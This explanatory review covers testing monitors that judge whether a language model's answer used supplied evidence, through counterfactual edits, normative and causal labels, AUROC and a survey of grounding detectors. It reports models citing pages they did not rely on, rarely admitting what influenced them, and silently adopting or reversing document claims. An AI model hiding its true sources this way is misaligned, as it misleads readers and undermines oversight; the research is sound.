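# Ground-truth datasets for validating evidence-use monitors with counterfactual inputs

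## What an evidence-use monitor claims and how the claim can be tested

An evidence-use monitor is a tool for judging whether an AI model's answer depended on the evidence supplied with the question, such as a document, an image, a recording or a web search result. Such tools are needed because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer many questions without evidence by drawing on the large stock of facts they learned in training. Researchers call this stock parametric memory, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A law firm that connects a model to its own files wants answers from those files. If the model answers from memory instead and cites a file, the reader has no obvious way to notice.

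A monitor can be wrong, so testing it requires cases where the correct verdict is known in advance. A direct way to make such cases is to change the evidence and ask the model again.

### How evidence reaches a model

For text, the usual arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe as coupling a frozen language model with outside knowledge that can be updated. In the common form, which Weber (2026) sets out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, software splits a document collection into chunks beforehand and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the chunks with the most similar vectors and pastes them into the prompt. The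 model takes no part in the search and receives the chunks as plain text. *R³AG* (2026) uses a typical layout, with an instruction to answer from the given documents, followed by five numbered documents with their titles and then the question. This layout doesn't force the model to take the answer from the documents if it can recall the answer from training.

Multimodal models take images or audio as well as text. In the dominant design, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), a separate encoder turns the image or audio into vectors, and a small "connector" maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The model can then ignore the image or audio as it can any other part of its input. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its free-form accuracy on one set of visual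 questions when the images were removed. A correct answer about an image is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

An agent gathers its evidence step by step. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request for a tool, outside code runs the tool, and the result goes back into the conversation. In the loop that Weber calls reason-and-act, the model then considers the result, calls another tool if needed, and continues until it judges the task complete. Results can include images and audio as well as text under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. Agents are harder to test because the model chooses what to look up next, so one altered result can change everything the agent sees afterwards.

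### What a monitor reads

Some monitors, called output-only monitors, use only text. Such a monitor might check whether the answer follows from the retrieved passage, or collect several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree.

White-box monitors read the model's internal activity: hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer), attention (the weights that set how much each position draws on earlier ones) and the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false or unfounded answers, classifies tools that need only the probabilities as "gray-box". White-box in the wider sense includes these tools, and both kinds need more access than many commercial models offer.

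A concrete white-box design is the one that Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, proposed. It processes the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents in the prompt and once with random ones, and measures how far the next-word probabilities move apart. A wide gap counts as reliance on the documents. A second measurement follows the model's prediction through its layers and counts late settling as reliance on memory. If E is the first score and I the second, the suspicion attached to each word is

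λ·I − (1 − λ)·E,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and the score for the whole answer is the average over its words. Both measurements are sensible proxies, but they are proxies. A prediction might settle late because the model drew on memory, or simply because the word was hard to predict. Whether the number tracks use of the documents is a question for a test.

Asking the model what it relied on takes fewer resources but does not work well. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion changed the answer, nine of the eleven models acknowledged its influence in only 1 to 31 percent of cases.

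### Why a correct, well-cited answer settles so little

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the first iPhone went on sale. The assistant runs a search, which returns a page that gives the date as June 29, 2007. It answers with that date and cites the page.

The answer is correct, and the page supports it. A piece of evidence supports a statement if it backs the statement when read on its own, whether or not the model relied on that evidence. Any checker that compares the answer with the page will pass this answer, which is the right result if the checker is meant to test support.

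But the model could have produced the same output in two ways. It may have read the date off the page, or it may have recalled 2007 from training and then picked a citation that agreed with what it was going to write anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the second case post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A reader can check only the first two conditions from the text. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether its one-sentence document gives Paris as the capital or is about snow melting on hills.

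Whether the model read the page or recalled the answer hardly matters for the iPhone's date, since anyone can open the page and confirm it. It matters when the page has changed since the model's training. A model that recalls a drug's dose while citing the current guideline will be right until the guideline changes the dose, so until then its answers look the same as those of a model that reads the guideline.

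### Changing the date

To tell the two histories apart, the tester has to make the page disagree with the model's memory. The tester does this with a counterfactual input, a copy of the original in which one chosen piece of evidence is different. Here the copy has 2004 wherever the page had 2007, and the tester asks the question again with everything else the same. This is an answer-changing edit, because the correct answer for an assistant instructed to answer from the page is now 2004. The edit also produces a conflict item, a test case in which two sources of evidence, or evidence and memory, point to different answers. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports this kind of test on six open models, and its transcripts include real examples of the answers a model can give.

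- The new date. The answer is 2004, and since the tester made that date up, it almost certainly came from the page. One model in the study reported, with two citations, that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967. That is absurd as history and entirely faithful to the altered passages.
- The old date. The answer is still 2007, which the page no longer contains. The natural reading is that the model answered from memory. A model whose passages gave 1952 for the film *Smokey and the Bandit* answered 1977, the true year, and cited three of the passages. There is some room for doubt, because a model could have relied on the true page and balked only at the false one.
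- Both dates. The model reports 2004, adds that it has 2007 on record, and perhaps suggests that the page contains an error. It has plainly processed the page. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context, because they do assert the planted date; another tester could reasonably keep them apart. The choice is not a detail, since about a quarter of the records from the largest model in the study were of this kind.
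- Neither date. The model declines to answer, gives a third date or retreats to "the late 2000s". The test yields no verdict and the tester drops the case. Abbas and colleagues lost between 19 and 24 percent of their records this way, and if the dropped cases differ from the rest, the final rates are off by an unknown amount.

The new date shows that the page could override the model's memory, but not that the model needed the page. With the page removed, the same model might well still answer 2007, and a removal test would then record no influence where a substitution test records use. Zhou and colleagues define influence by removal, so they do not count a page as influential if it only reinforces what the model would have answered anyway. The two tests often give different results. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that one mid-sized model could produce without any passages, and in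 191 of them it still followed the altered passages. A report that a model "used" its evidence means little unless it specifies whether the tester removed or altered that evidence.

### An edit that should change nothing

The tester prepares a second copy of the page with an answer-preserving edit, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The edit might change the phone's price, or reword the sentence about the launch while keeping 2007. The assistant should still answer 2007.

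This copy guards against a misreading of the first. Language models can react to small changes in their prompts, and many systems pick their words partly at random, so an answer can shift between two runs for reasons that have nothing to do with the date. If rewording the page also knocks the answer off 2007, the shift to some other answer under the first edit is much less informative. (A placebo edit is a stricter version, made by the same procedure and of the same size as the answer-changing one.)

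Including pages that are reworded without changing the answer also helps expose a monitor that has learned to detect tampering instead of evidence use. Such a monitor could look excellent on a test set where every altered page changes the answer. On a reworded page, however, its score would change when it should stay roughly the same.

An answer-preserving edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it can have other effects. When Jain and Vedam (2026) added a second copy of a passage in *CUE-R*, the models' answers often stayed the same but their stated confidence changed.

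### Turning verdicts into a score

Changing the page reveals a lot, but it cannot replace a monitor in a live system. Nobody knows in advance which fact to alter, every check requires generating at least one more answer, and an agent that has sent an email cannot safely be run again. The tester therefore uses page changes once, to label a set of cases, and then checks whether a monitor that needs less computation ranks those cases correctly.

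The standard summary of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. In an example with four invented cases, a positive is an answer that followed the changed date, and a higher score means the monitor rates it more likely that the page was used.

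| Question | Answer after the edit | Label | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a village library | New date | Used | 0.9 |
| First moon landing | Old date | Not used | 0.6 |
| First iPhone | New date | Used | 0.4 |
| Fall of the Berlin Wall | Old date | Not used | 0.2 |

Two positives and two negatives make four pairs. The library (0.9) scores above both negatives. The iPhone (0.4) scores above the Berlin Wall (0.2) but below the moon landing (0.6). Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the monitor ranks cases backwards.

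AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.75, so it can't be used to choose the cut-off between "used" and "not used". With a cut-off at 0.5, this monitor classifies the library and Berlin Wall cases correctly and the other two incorrectly, which is no better than chance. Four cases are also far too few, since a single pair in the wrong order lowers the AUROC by 0.25. The meaning of a high score depends on which class an author treats as positive. In *OpenHalDet* it is the faulty answer, so a high score there indicates a fault.

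### What a validation set has to supply

A set that can test a monitor needs inputs, a label for each input, and a reason to trust the label.

The inputs are the original question and page, their altered copies, and the exact instructions given to the model. The instructions are included because "answer from the page" and "answer as accurately as you can" have different correct answers when the page is false. A white-box monitor also needs access to the model as it processes each input, because saved answers don't include the model's hidden states.

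The label is either normative (whether the evidence should change the answer) or causal (whether changing it did change this model's answer).

The part of a test most easily neglected is the reason to trust its labels. In the iPhone case, the tester invented 2004 and so knows where that answer came from, but an answer of 2007 can be attributed to memory only if 2007 is gone from everything the model could see. Abbas and colleagues at first replaced dates in the body of each passage but not in the titles, so a model that read the old year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" was labelled as answering from memory. After they corrected the titles and removed questions that contained the date, the share of answers labelled "memory" fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent on one model. An answer can also match the evidence by chance, so Zhou and colleagues draw four answers with the evidence removed.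 They call the evidence influential only if the model had given the answer it points to and at most one of the four repeats that answer. If three or four repeat it, they label the evidence not influential, and if exactly two do, they assign no label.

Human annotators cannot replace these tests by carefully reading the original page and answer. They can judge very well whether the page supports the answer, but they cannot label whether the model used the page from the text alone. A model can produce the same wording and citation whether it read the answer off the page or recalled it from memory.

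## Whether evidence should matter and whether it did

The normative label and the causal label both come from comparing an original input with an edited copy, but they compare different things. Write q for the question, e for the evidence, e′ for the edited evidence and f for the model, so that f(q, e) is the answer the model gives. Write A(q, e) for the correct answer under a stated task rule, such as "answer from the page". Then

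- the normative label N is 1 if A(q, e) ≠ A(q, e′), and 0 if they are the same;
- the causal label C is 1 if f(q, e) ≠ f(q, e′), and 0 if they are the same.

A tester can determine N before running anything, because its definition doesn't involve the model. C can be computed even for a question that nobody can answer, since its definition doesn't use the correct answer. In both definitions, "≠" means a difference in meaning, not just in wording.

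### The four combinations

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) changes "HER2-positive" to "HER2-negative" in cancer patients' charts. HER2 is a protein that some breast tumors carry in excess, and the drug trastuzumab targets it, so this edit should remove trastuzumab from the recommended treatment. A hypothetical edit that moves a routine appointment from Tuesday to Thursday should leave the recommendation unchanged.

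| Edit to the chart | N | Model's response | C | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive becomes negative | 1 | Drops trastuzumab | 1 | Used as it should be |
| HER2-positive becomes negative | 1 | Keeps trastuzumab | 0 | Wrongly ignored |
| Appointment moves to Thursday | 0 | Drops trastuzumab | 1 | Wrongly swayed |
| Appointment moves to Thursday | 0 | Keeps trastuzumab | 0 | Rightly unaffected |

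The description in the last column can be wrong even when both labels are correct. A model that responds to the HER2 edit by adding another HER2 drug also has N = 1 and C = 1, although its answer changed in the wrong direction. It is therefore safer to store the correct answers and check the model's answers against them both before and after the edit.

Accuracy can also depend on the direction of the edit. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) reports results for 28 models on changes to patient details that should make a medication warning appear or disappear. Mean accuracy was 57.7 percent when the warning should appear and 37.1 percent when it should disappear, and 25 of the models showed this gap. A test set with only edits that call for new warnings would make these models look more responsive than they are.

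### The same distinction in earlier work

Wallat and colleagues draw a similar distinction, in other terms, between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited page supports the statement. Support involves one page and one statement, whereas N compares two versions of a page, but neither depends on the model. Wallat and colleagues also allow that a faithful model may produce the same statement in another way, such as from memory, after someone alters the cited fact, so C = 0 does not prove that the model ignored the original page.

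*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most formal version of this distinction. A corroborative attribution links a statement to a source that supports it by exact match, paraphrase or logical implication, regardless of which model produced the statement. A contributive attribution is specific to one model and depends on how that model would have answered if its developers had trained it without the source. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. The source contributed if the retrained model answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answers "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing as the original answer. Worledge and colleagues restrict this definition to training data, but editing the prompt applies the same logic to evidence supplied with the question and takes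 far less compute than retraining.

Research on explanations of model behavior offers a looser parallel. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of quality or human-written correct answers, because both bias the test towards what the model ought to have done. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because the highlighting shows when to trust the model, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

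### What a test on one label leaves open

A monitor can work similarly to that imaginary tool if it reads the question and both versions of the page, never looks at the model, and gives a score of 1 when the edit touches the fact in question and 0 otherwise. On 100 pairs, half with answer-changing edits and half with answer-preserving ones, this monitor would have a perfect AUROC of 1 against the normative label.

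Now suppose the model followed 40 of the 50 answer-changing edits and also changed its answer after 5 of the 50 answer-preserving ones. The same monitor has an AUROC of about 0.85 against the causal label. It has no information about the model and scores well only because this model usually responds to edits as it should, so the two labels mostly agree. Among the 50 answer-changing edits alone, the monitor gives every case the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot pick out the ten cases in which the model ignored its evidence.

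Even a monitor that detects influence perfectly does not show whether the influence was appropriate. It would give high scores both to a model that dropped trastuzumab because of the HER2 result and to one that dropped it because of the appointment. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, measure influence first and judge it afterwards. They showed five open models different subsets of a patient's findings and looked for combinations that moved the model's preferred diagnosis by more than the separate findings would. Five medical reviewers then examined 130 strong combinations and judged 111 clinically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In one invalid combination, "no recent travel" made the model treat allergic sinusitis as more likely. Liao and colleagues chose the sample to include many suspicious cases, so it does not give an error rate for the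 models, but it does show that strong influence is often legitimate.

### The same edit under different task rules

N depends on the task rule, and reasonable rules give different values for it. In the iPhone example, the tester might change the launch year on the page from 2007 to 2004, or delete it.

| Task rule | Correct response if the page has 2004 | Correct response if the page has no date |
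|---|---|---|
| Summarize the page | Report 2004 | Report no date |
| Answer only from the page | 2004 | "I don't know" |
| Answer as accurately as possible | 2007 | 2007 |

Under the first two rules, N is 1 for both edits. Under the last rule, N is 0, so the label for a model that switches to 2004 changes from "used as it should be" to "wrongly swayed", even though its output is the same.

Published test sets use all of these rules. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differed only in that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made the opposite claim. They argue that a summarizer should report either claim as written, just as a tool that extracts clinical notes should keep a patient's reported symptoms even when they conflict with medical knowledge. Every alignment-trained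 model was less faithful to the opposite claim, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries reversed that claim without notice to the reader.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a passage that contains the key information with a minimally altered one that lacks it. The model should answer when given the first passage and abstain when given the second, even if it could answer correctly from its training.

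Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, take the opposite position from Zahraei and colleagues on false content. They added a misleading sentence to medical exam questions and counted following it as a failure. Mean accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1 to 38.0 percent. Their labels are valid only if the added sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged, and a clinical panel checked this on a sample. The panel found that it did in 84.3 percent of reviews, so a noticeable minority of the normative labels may be doubtful.

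### MedCounterFact and whether to follow absurd evidence

The disagreement is sharpest when the evidence is absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedCounterFact, a dataset built from 203 questions about clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with a treatment than with a comparison treatment, and comes with reports of the relevant trials. Mo and colleagues used a language model to replace the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports, and changed nothing else. The replacement was a nonsense word such as "blirbex", a real but usually mismatched medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. This gave 809 edited items rather than 812, because the language model refused to write three of the toxic ones.

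Nine models answered with and without the trial reports, and could always choose "Uncertain". Without the reports, they chose it more often for fake treatments than for real ones, but with the reports they mostly gave the same answers for both. Even under a prompt that urged skepticism, switching to a fake treatment raised every model's share of "Uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. For toxic substances, up to 80 percent of outputs showed no sign that anything was wrong.

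Mo and colleagues also examined the hidden states of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it processed reports of trials of a toaster. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish real treatments from everyday objects using the model's hidden states. After "toaster" had appeared about six times in the altered reports, the classifier consistently labeled it a treatment. Inserting the word into random trial sentences did not have this effect. A white-box monitor could plausibly detect that a model has taken up evidence in this way, but the hidden states don't show whether it should have.

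The main score, called evidence adherence, is the share of answers that match the correct answer for the original treatment. "No difference" is correct for 46.3 percent of the original questions, so a model that always gave that answer would score 46.3 percent without reading anything. The score must therefore be compared with the score in the no-report condition. Mo and colleagues also point out that a higher score is not necessarily better.

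The models gave the same answers after the treatment was renamed, and whether they should have depends on the task. Renaming the treatment doesn't change what the trials found, so the answers should stay the same if the task is to report those findings. If the task is to give sound medical advice, the answers should have changed, because the correct answer for mustard gas is presumably "Uncertain" or a refusal.

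There is a good argument for following the reports in at least some cases. A model cannot distinguish "blirbex" from a real drug whose name is newer than its training data, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would be useless for new research. This argument does not apply to mustard gas, which the model can already identify as poisonous. Mo and colleagues decline to prescribe a general rule, but they think current models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness, and note that a healthcare provider would question improbable evidence. Their strongest finding is probably that the models treated the two cases so similarly, since a rule that gave any weight to safety would treat them differently.

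### Following a false document silently or openly

A model can also follow a document and warn the reader about it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*. They kept only exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time without a document. They then had a language model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

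In the multiple-choice part of the study, which also used two older sets of conflict items, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Most often, the models that failed took the document's answer without noting a problem, a failure called silent adoption. Less often, models flagged the conflict but still took the document's answer, most visibly the Gemini and Qwen models. Gemini and the two open-weight models also noted conflicts much more often in their reasoning than in their justifications to the user.

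If the tester compares only the chosen answers, a model that adopts evidence silently gets the same causal label as one that adopts it but flags it, although only the second warns the reader. Disclosure would settle part of the dispute about absurd evidence. Zahraei and colleagues accept a faithful summary followed by a clearly separate disclaimer, so a model can report a false claim accurately and still warn the reader.

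In realistic writing tasks, nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but only roughly a quarter did when the documents were most plausible, which is when readers most need the warning.

### Registering the expected change in advance

Turk combines the two labels in a single number, the Causal Sensitivity Score. Before running any model, Turk wrote a catalog of 12 edits to patients' charts, with the expected change in treatment and a scoring rule for each. On the HER2 edit, a model scores 1 if it drops all the HER2 drugs, 0.5 if it drops some or only hedges, and 0 if it leaves them in place. A second language model applies the rule, and the final score is the average. Fixing the rules in advance prevents a researcher from choosing the rule that makes the results look best.

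Turk ran six models on 224 cancer cases and compared their sensitivity with an existing score that measures overlap with the treatments an expert panel chose. Grok 4.20 was last on overlap and first on sensitivity, while GPT-5 was first on overlap and fourth on sensitivity. The rank correlation was −0.49, but with only six models a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). The difference between the two measures is clearer in individual cases than in the ranking, because a model that always proposes the same standard drug for a given cancer can overlap well with the experts without ever using information about the patient.

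Every model did badly when the edit added or removed a past operation, with scores from 0.039 to 0.172. Turk calls this a universal blind spot, but the evidence for that is weak because many of the edits made no medical sense. Medical annotators reviewed 49 of these cases, and at least one annotator flagged 29 as incoherent. Some edits added a curative operation to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly did not change its answer scored 0. Turk reports that scores stayed low among the coherent cases, but there were only 20 of those across all six models. Other charts still mentioned the operation elsewhere after the edit deleted the main entry.

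No independent clinician had vetted the catalog, and registering an expectation in advance does not make it correct. Recording whether evidence should matter (N) separately from whether it did (C) would at least have made wrong expectations easier to fix. If a doctor later corrected the expected response, the record that the model left its recommendation unchanged would still be valid.

### Why a causal label does not transfer

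The symbol f covers the exact model version, the full prompt and the method of choosing words, and changing any of these can change C.

The model version matters even within one family. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much less faithfully models summarized unwelcome claims than welcome ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3, the gap was 6.3 points after the first stage of post-training and 26.1 after the next, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers. Liao and colleagues found that removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, reduced two models' preference for that diagnosis. The top diagnosis changed only for the model with the smaller drop in preference. An edit can therefore change a model's confidence while C stays at 0.

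Changing the prompt has effects of similar size. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to reason before summarizing, its gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. On 100 of Turk's surgery edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.07 with the chart in its prompt and 0.27 when it fetched sections of the chart with a tool.

Random word choice can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time, and an edit does not change these odds. One run before the edit and one after will still disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so nearly a third of such cases would have C = 1 even though the edit had no effect. Testers can make the model choose its most likely word at every step, as Zahraei and colleagues did, which largely removes the randomness but yields labels for that setting only. Alternatively, they can draw several answers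 before and after the edit and compare the proportions. Luo and colleagues drew five per question in their multiple-choice tests.

A published dataset can therefore supply edited inputs and normative labels that work for any model, as long as it includes the task rule. Causal labels require a new run whenever the model, prompt or sampling method changes. For example, a white-box monitor that reads the hidden states of one version of Llama needs labels from that version, generated with the prompt used in deployment.

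## How existing grounding detectors have been validated

A causal label holds only for one model under one prompt, so anyone testing a detector against causal labels has to produce them. Most developers of grounding detectors, which flag statements that the supplied documents do not support, have instead used existing labels or ones that a language model could assign cheaply.

Grounding detectors are usually validated against labels from annotators, who read the documents and the answer and mark whatever the documents do not support. RAGTruth (2024) contains such labels for nearly 18,000 answers by six models. ReDeEP, a prominent detector from 2025, and LUMINA, by Yeh and colleagues, were both tested on it. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) also uses RAGTruth to test DarkLens, which reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Four other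 papers from 2026 describe detectors in which a separate open model reads the finished text: *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski), *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues), *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy) and *SIRIN*.

Other labels record whether the answer is correct. For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare answers with reference answers on 17 datasets, then scored 16 detectors against its labels. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) uses RAGTruth and a second dataset that GPT-4 labeled this way. Under a correctness label, a true answer from memory counts as sound even if the model ignored the document.

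A few developers varied the model's input. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) compared answers with and without an image, and *The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, 2026) compared answers with and without retrieved text. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) used some prompts whose answers the model could only recall and others whose answers it could only read in the prompt. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) gave models the same question with and without the key passage, but had Gemini judge each answer only against the documents supplied for that answer.

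| Detector or measure | What it reads | What the label records | Did a changed input produce the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Attention and other activity in the answering model | Support, judged by people | No |
| LUMINA, Yeh and colleagues | Word probabilities with real and random documents | Support, judged by people | No, the change only produces the signal |
| *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* | A graph of the model's internal reasoning | Support, judged by people; correctness, judged by GPT-4 | No |
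| CORTEX, Furumai and colleagues | Hidden states of a stand-in model with and without the documents | Support, judged by people or GPT-4o | No, the change only produces the signal |
| RAGognizer, Ridder and colleagues | Hidden states | Support, judged by Gemini or people | No, although half the prompts lack the key passage |
| Grounding Probe, Rathmayr and colleagues | Hidden states of a stand-in model | Support, judged by people | No |
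| DarkLens, Kuleshova and colleagues | Hidden states of the answering model | Support, judged by people | No |
| Probes in *SIRIN* | Hidden states of a stand-in model | Support, judged by people | No |
| Proxy analyzer, Singh and colleagues | Attention and other activity in a stand-in model | Mainly support, judged by people | No |
| AttriWiki probe, Brink and colleagues | Hidden states of the answering model | Whether the model could only recall or only read the answer | Yes, a name removed from the passage |
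| Mirage Probes, Ben-Levi and colleagues | Hidden states of the answering model | Agreement with the answer given without the image | Yes, the image removed |
| Attention mass, Jung and Wang | Attention to the image | Correctness with and without retrieved text | Yes, text added, but the image unchanged |

In nine of the twelve rows, the label comes from judging a single answer, without comparing it to the model's answer when the input changes. All nine rely at least partly on RAGTruth. Of the remaining three, only the AttriWiki probe has also been tested on planted false facts. Most of these detectors therefore lack counterfactual validation. The table is weighted towards recent white-box work, though, and other researchers have tested detectors on documents with substituted facts.

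### Task type as a shortcut on RAGTruth

RAGTruth can be misleading even as a test of support. It contains three tasks: question answering, summarization, and data-to-text, which means writing prose from structured records. Models make far more unsupported statements in data-to-text than in the other two. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a rule that flags every data-to-text answer, regardless of its content, and no other answers.

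On answers by Llama-2-7B, this rule has an AUROC of 0.712. The two versions of ReDeEP have 0.733 and 0.746. The rule's score follows from simple counting. The test set holds 150 answers per task, and annotators found unsupported statements in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The rule flags 123 of the 226 faulty answers (54.4 percent) and 27 of the 224 sound ones (12.1 percent). For a yes-or-no score,

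AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of faulty answers flagged − share of sound answers flagged),

which gives ½ + ½ × (0.544 − 0.121) = 0.712.

Within each task the rule is useless, because it gives every answer the same score. ReDeEP was not much better, with an AUROC of 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text, which is worse than chance. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, and it identified the data-to-text prompts perfectly. A white-box detector could therefore easily exploit the task type, though this does not prove that ReDeEP does.

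The detectors' performance also failed to transfer between datasets. When Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP on RAGTruth and tested it on Dolly, another question-answering set, its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.62 when they tuned it on Dolly itself. Five methods fitted to RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with naive rules and simple linear classifiers, and tuning on one dataset and testing on another.

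Later results are better but uneven. Ridder and colleagues trained RAGognizer on their own data, and it scored 0.90 on individual words in RAGTruth's question-answering task but only 0.77 on a third dataset. LettuceDetect, a text-only detector trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.96 on RAGTruth but only 0.61 on Ridder and colleagues' data. Singh and colleagues found that six to nine of their detector's signals, depending on the model, reversed direction on an unfamiliar benchmark. They attribute the reversals to document length, since they had cut training documents to 1,200 characters and the benchmark's documents averaged about 3,000.

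### Detectors that read someone else's answer

Rathmayr and colleagues reported their results by task and by generating model, which makes their scores easier to interpret. They give the documents, the question and the finished answer to a language model they call the observer, which generates no text. They average the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the words of the answer and fit a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) to these averages, using 15,090 labeled answers.

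With four observers, the probe reached 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave only 0.418 to 0.728, though with a single untuned prompt. For the best observer, scoring the three tasks separately and averaging the results lowers 0.894 to 0.859, so task type inflates this result much less than it did ReDeEP's. On answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 alone, the average is 0.818. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test data share one annotation convention, so a good test score cannot show whether the probe tracks grounding or the convention. Testing the probe on another dataset, HaluEval, eased this concern for questions (0.837 to 0.943) but not for summaries (0.643 to 0.704).

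The observer sees only text, so no amount of training can help it distinguish a model that read the iPhone's launch date off the page from one that recalled it, if their answers are identical. It might still beat chance against causal labels by judging how plausible it is that a model used the page, since an obscure detail is more likely to come from the page than a famous one.

CORTEX has the same limit, although it looks more like a counterfactual test. Furumai and colleagues pass the answer through a stand-in model twice, with and without the documents, and subtract one pass's hidden states from the other's. The answer is the same in both passes, so the difference measures how the documents affect the way the stand-in processes the answer, not whether they affected what the original model wrote.

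### The dark-space detector and its two classes

DarkLens does read the model that wrote the answer. In its last step, a language model multiplies its hidden state by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, to obtain a score for every word it could produce next. Some directions in the hidden state barely affect these scores. Kuleshova and colleagues call the 5 percent of directions with the least effect the "dark space". If P is the projection onto that space and h the hidden state, their measure of reliance on context is the ratio

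‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖,

the share of the hidden state's length that lies in the dark space. DarkLens sets this ratio against a second score for reliance on memory.

To show that the dark space matters for context, Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled its contents between word positions in four layers of Qwen3-8B. On NQ-Swap, a set of passages with substituted facts, the shuffle reduced how often the model preferred the passage's false answer from 88 to 22 percent of items. On three sets of factual questions without passages, the model's preference for the correct answer fell by only one or two percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the NQ-Swap figure fell less, from 83 to 65 percent.

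The two classes differ in format as well as in the source of the answer, since the context items have a passage and the memory items are yes-or-no questions without one. Shuffling positions might damage any task that involves finding something in a longer text, even if memory offers no competing answer. Two controls reduce this concern. An equally disruptive shuffle of other directions left the NQ-Swap figure at 81 percent, so general damage is not the explanation. Kuleshova and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the dark component on the conflict passages alone, which share a format, and the model followed the passages more or less often accordingly.

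These interventions are good evidence that the dark space helps models use context. They don't establish that the ratio identifies when a particular answer relies on context, and DarkLens's AUROCs, between 0.58 and 0.77, are for detecting unsupported answers. A more direct test would be whether the ratio is higher on the NQ-Swap items where the model followed the passage than on those where it did not. Attaching an irrelevant passage to the memory questions would remove most of the difference in format.

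### Proxies for the use of an image

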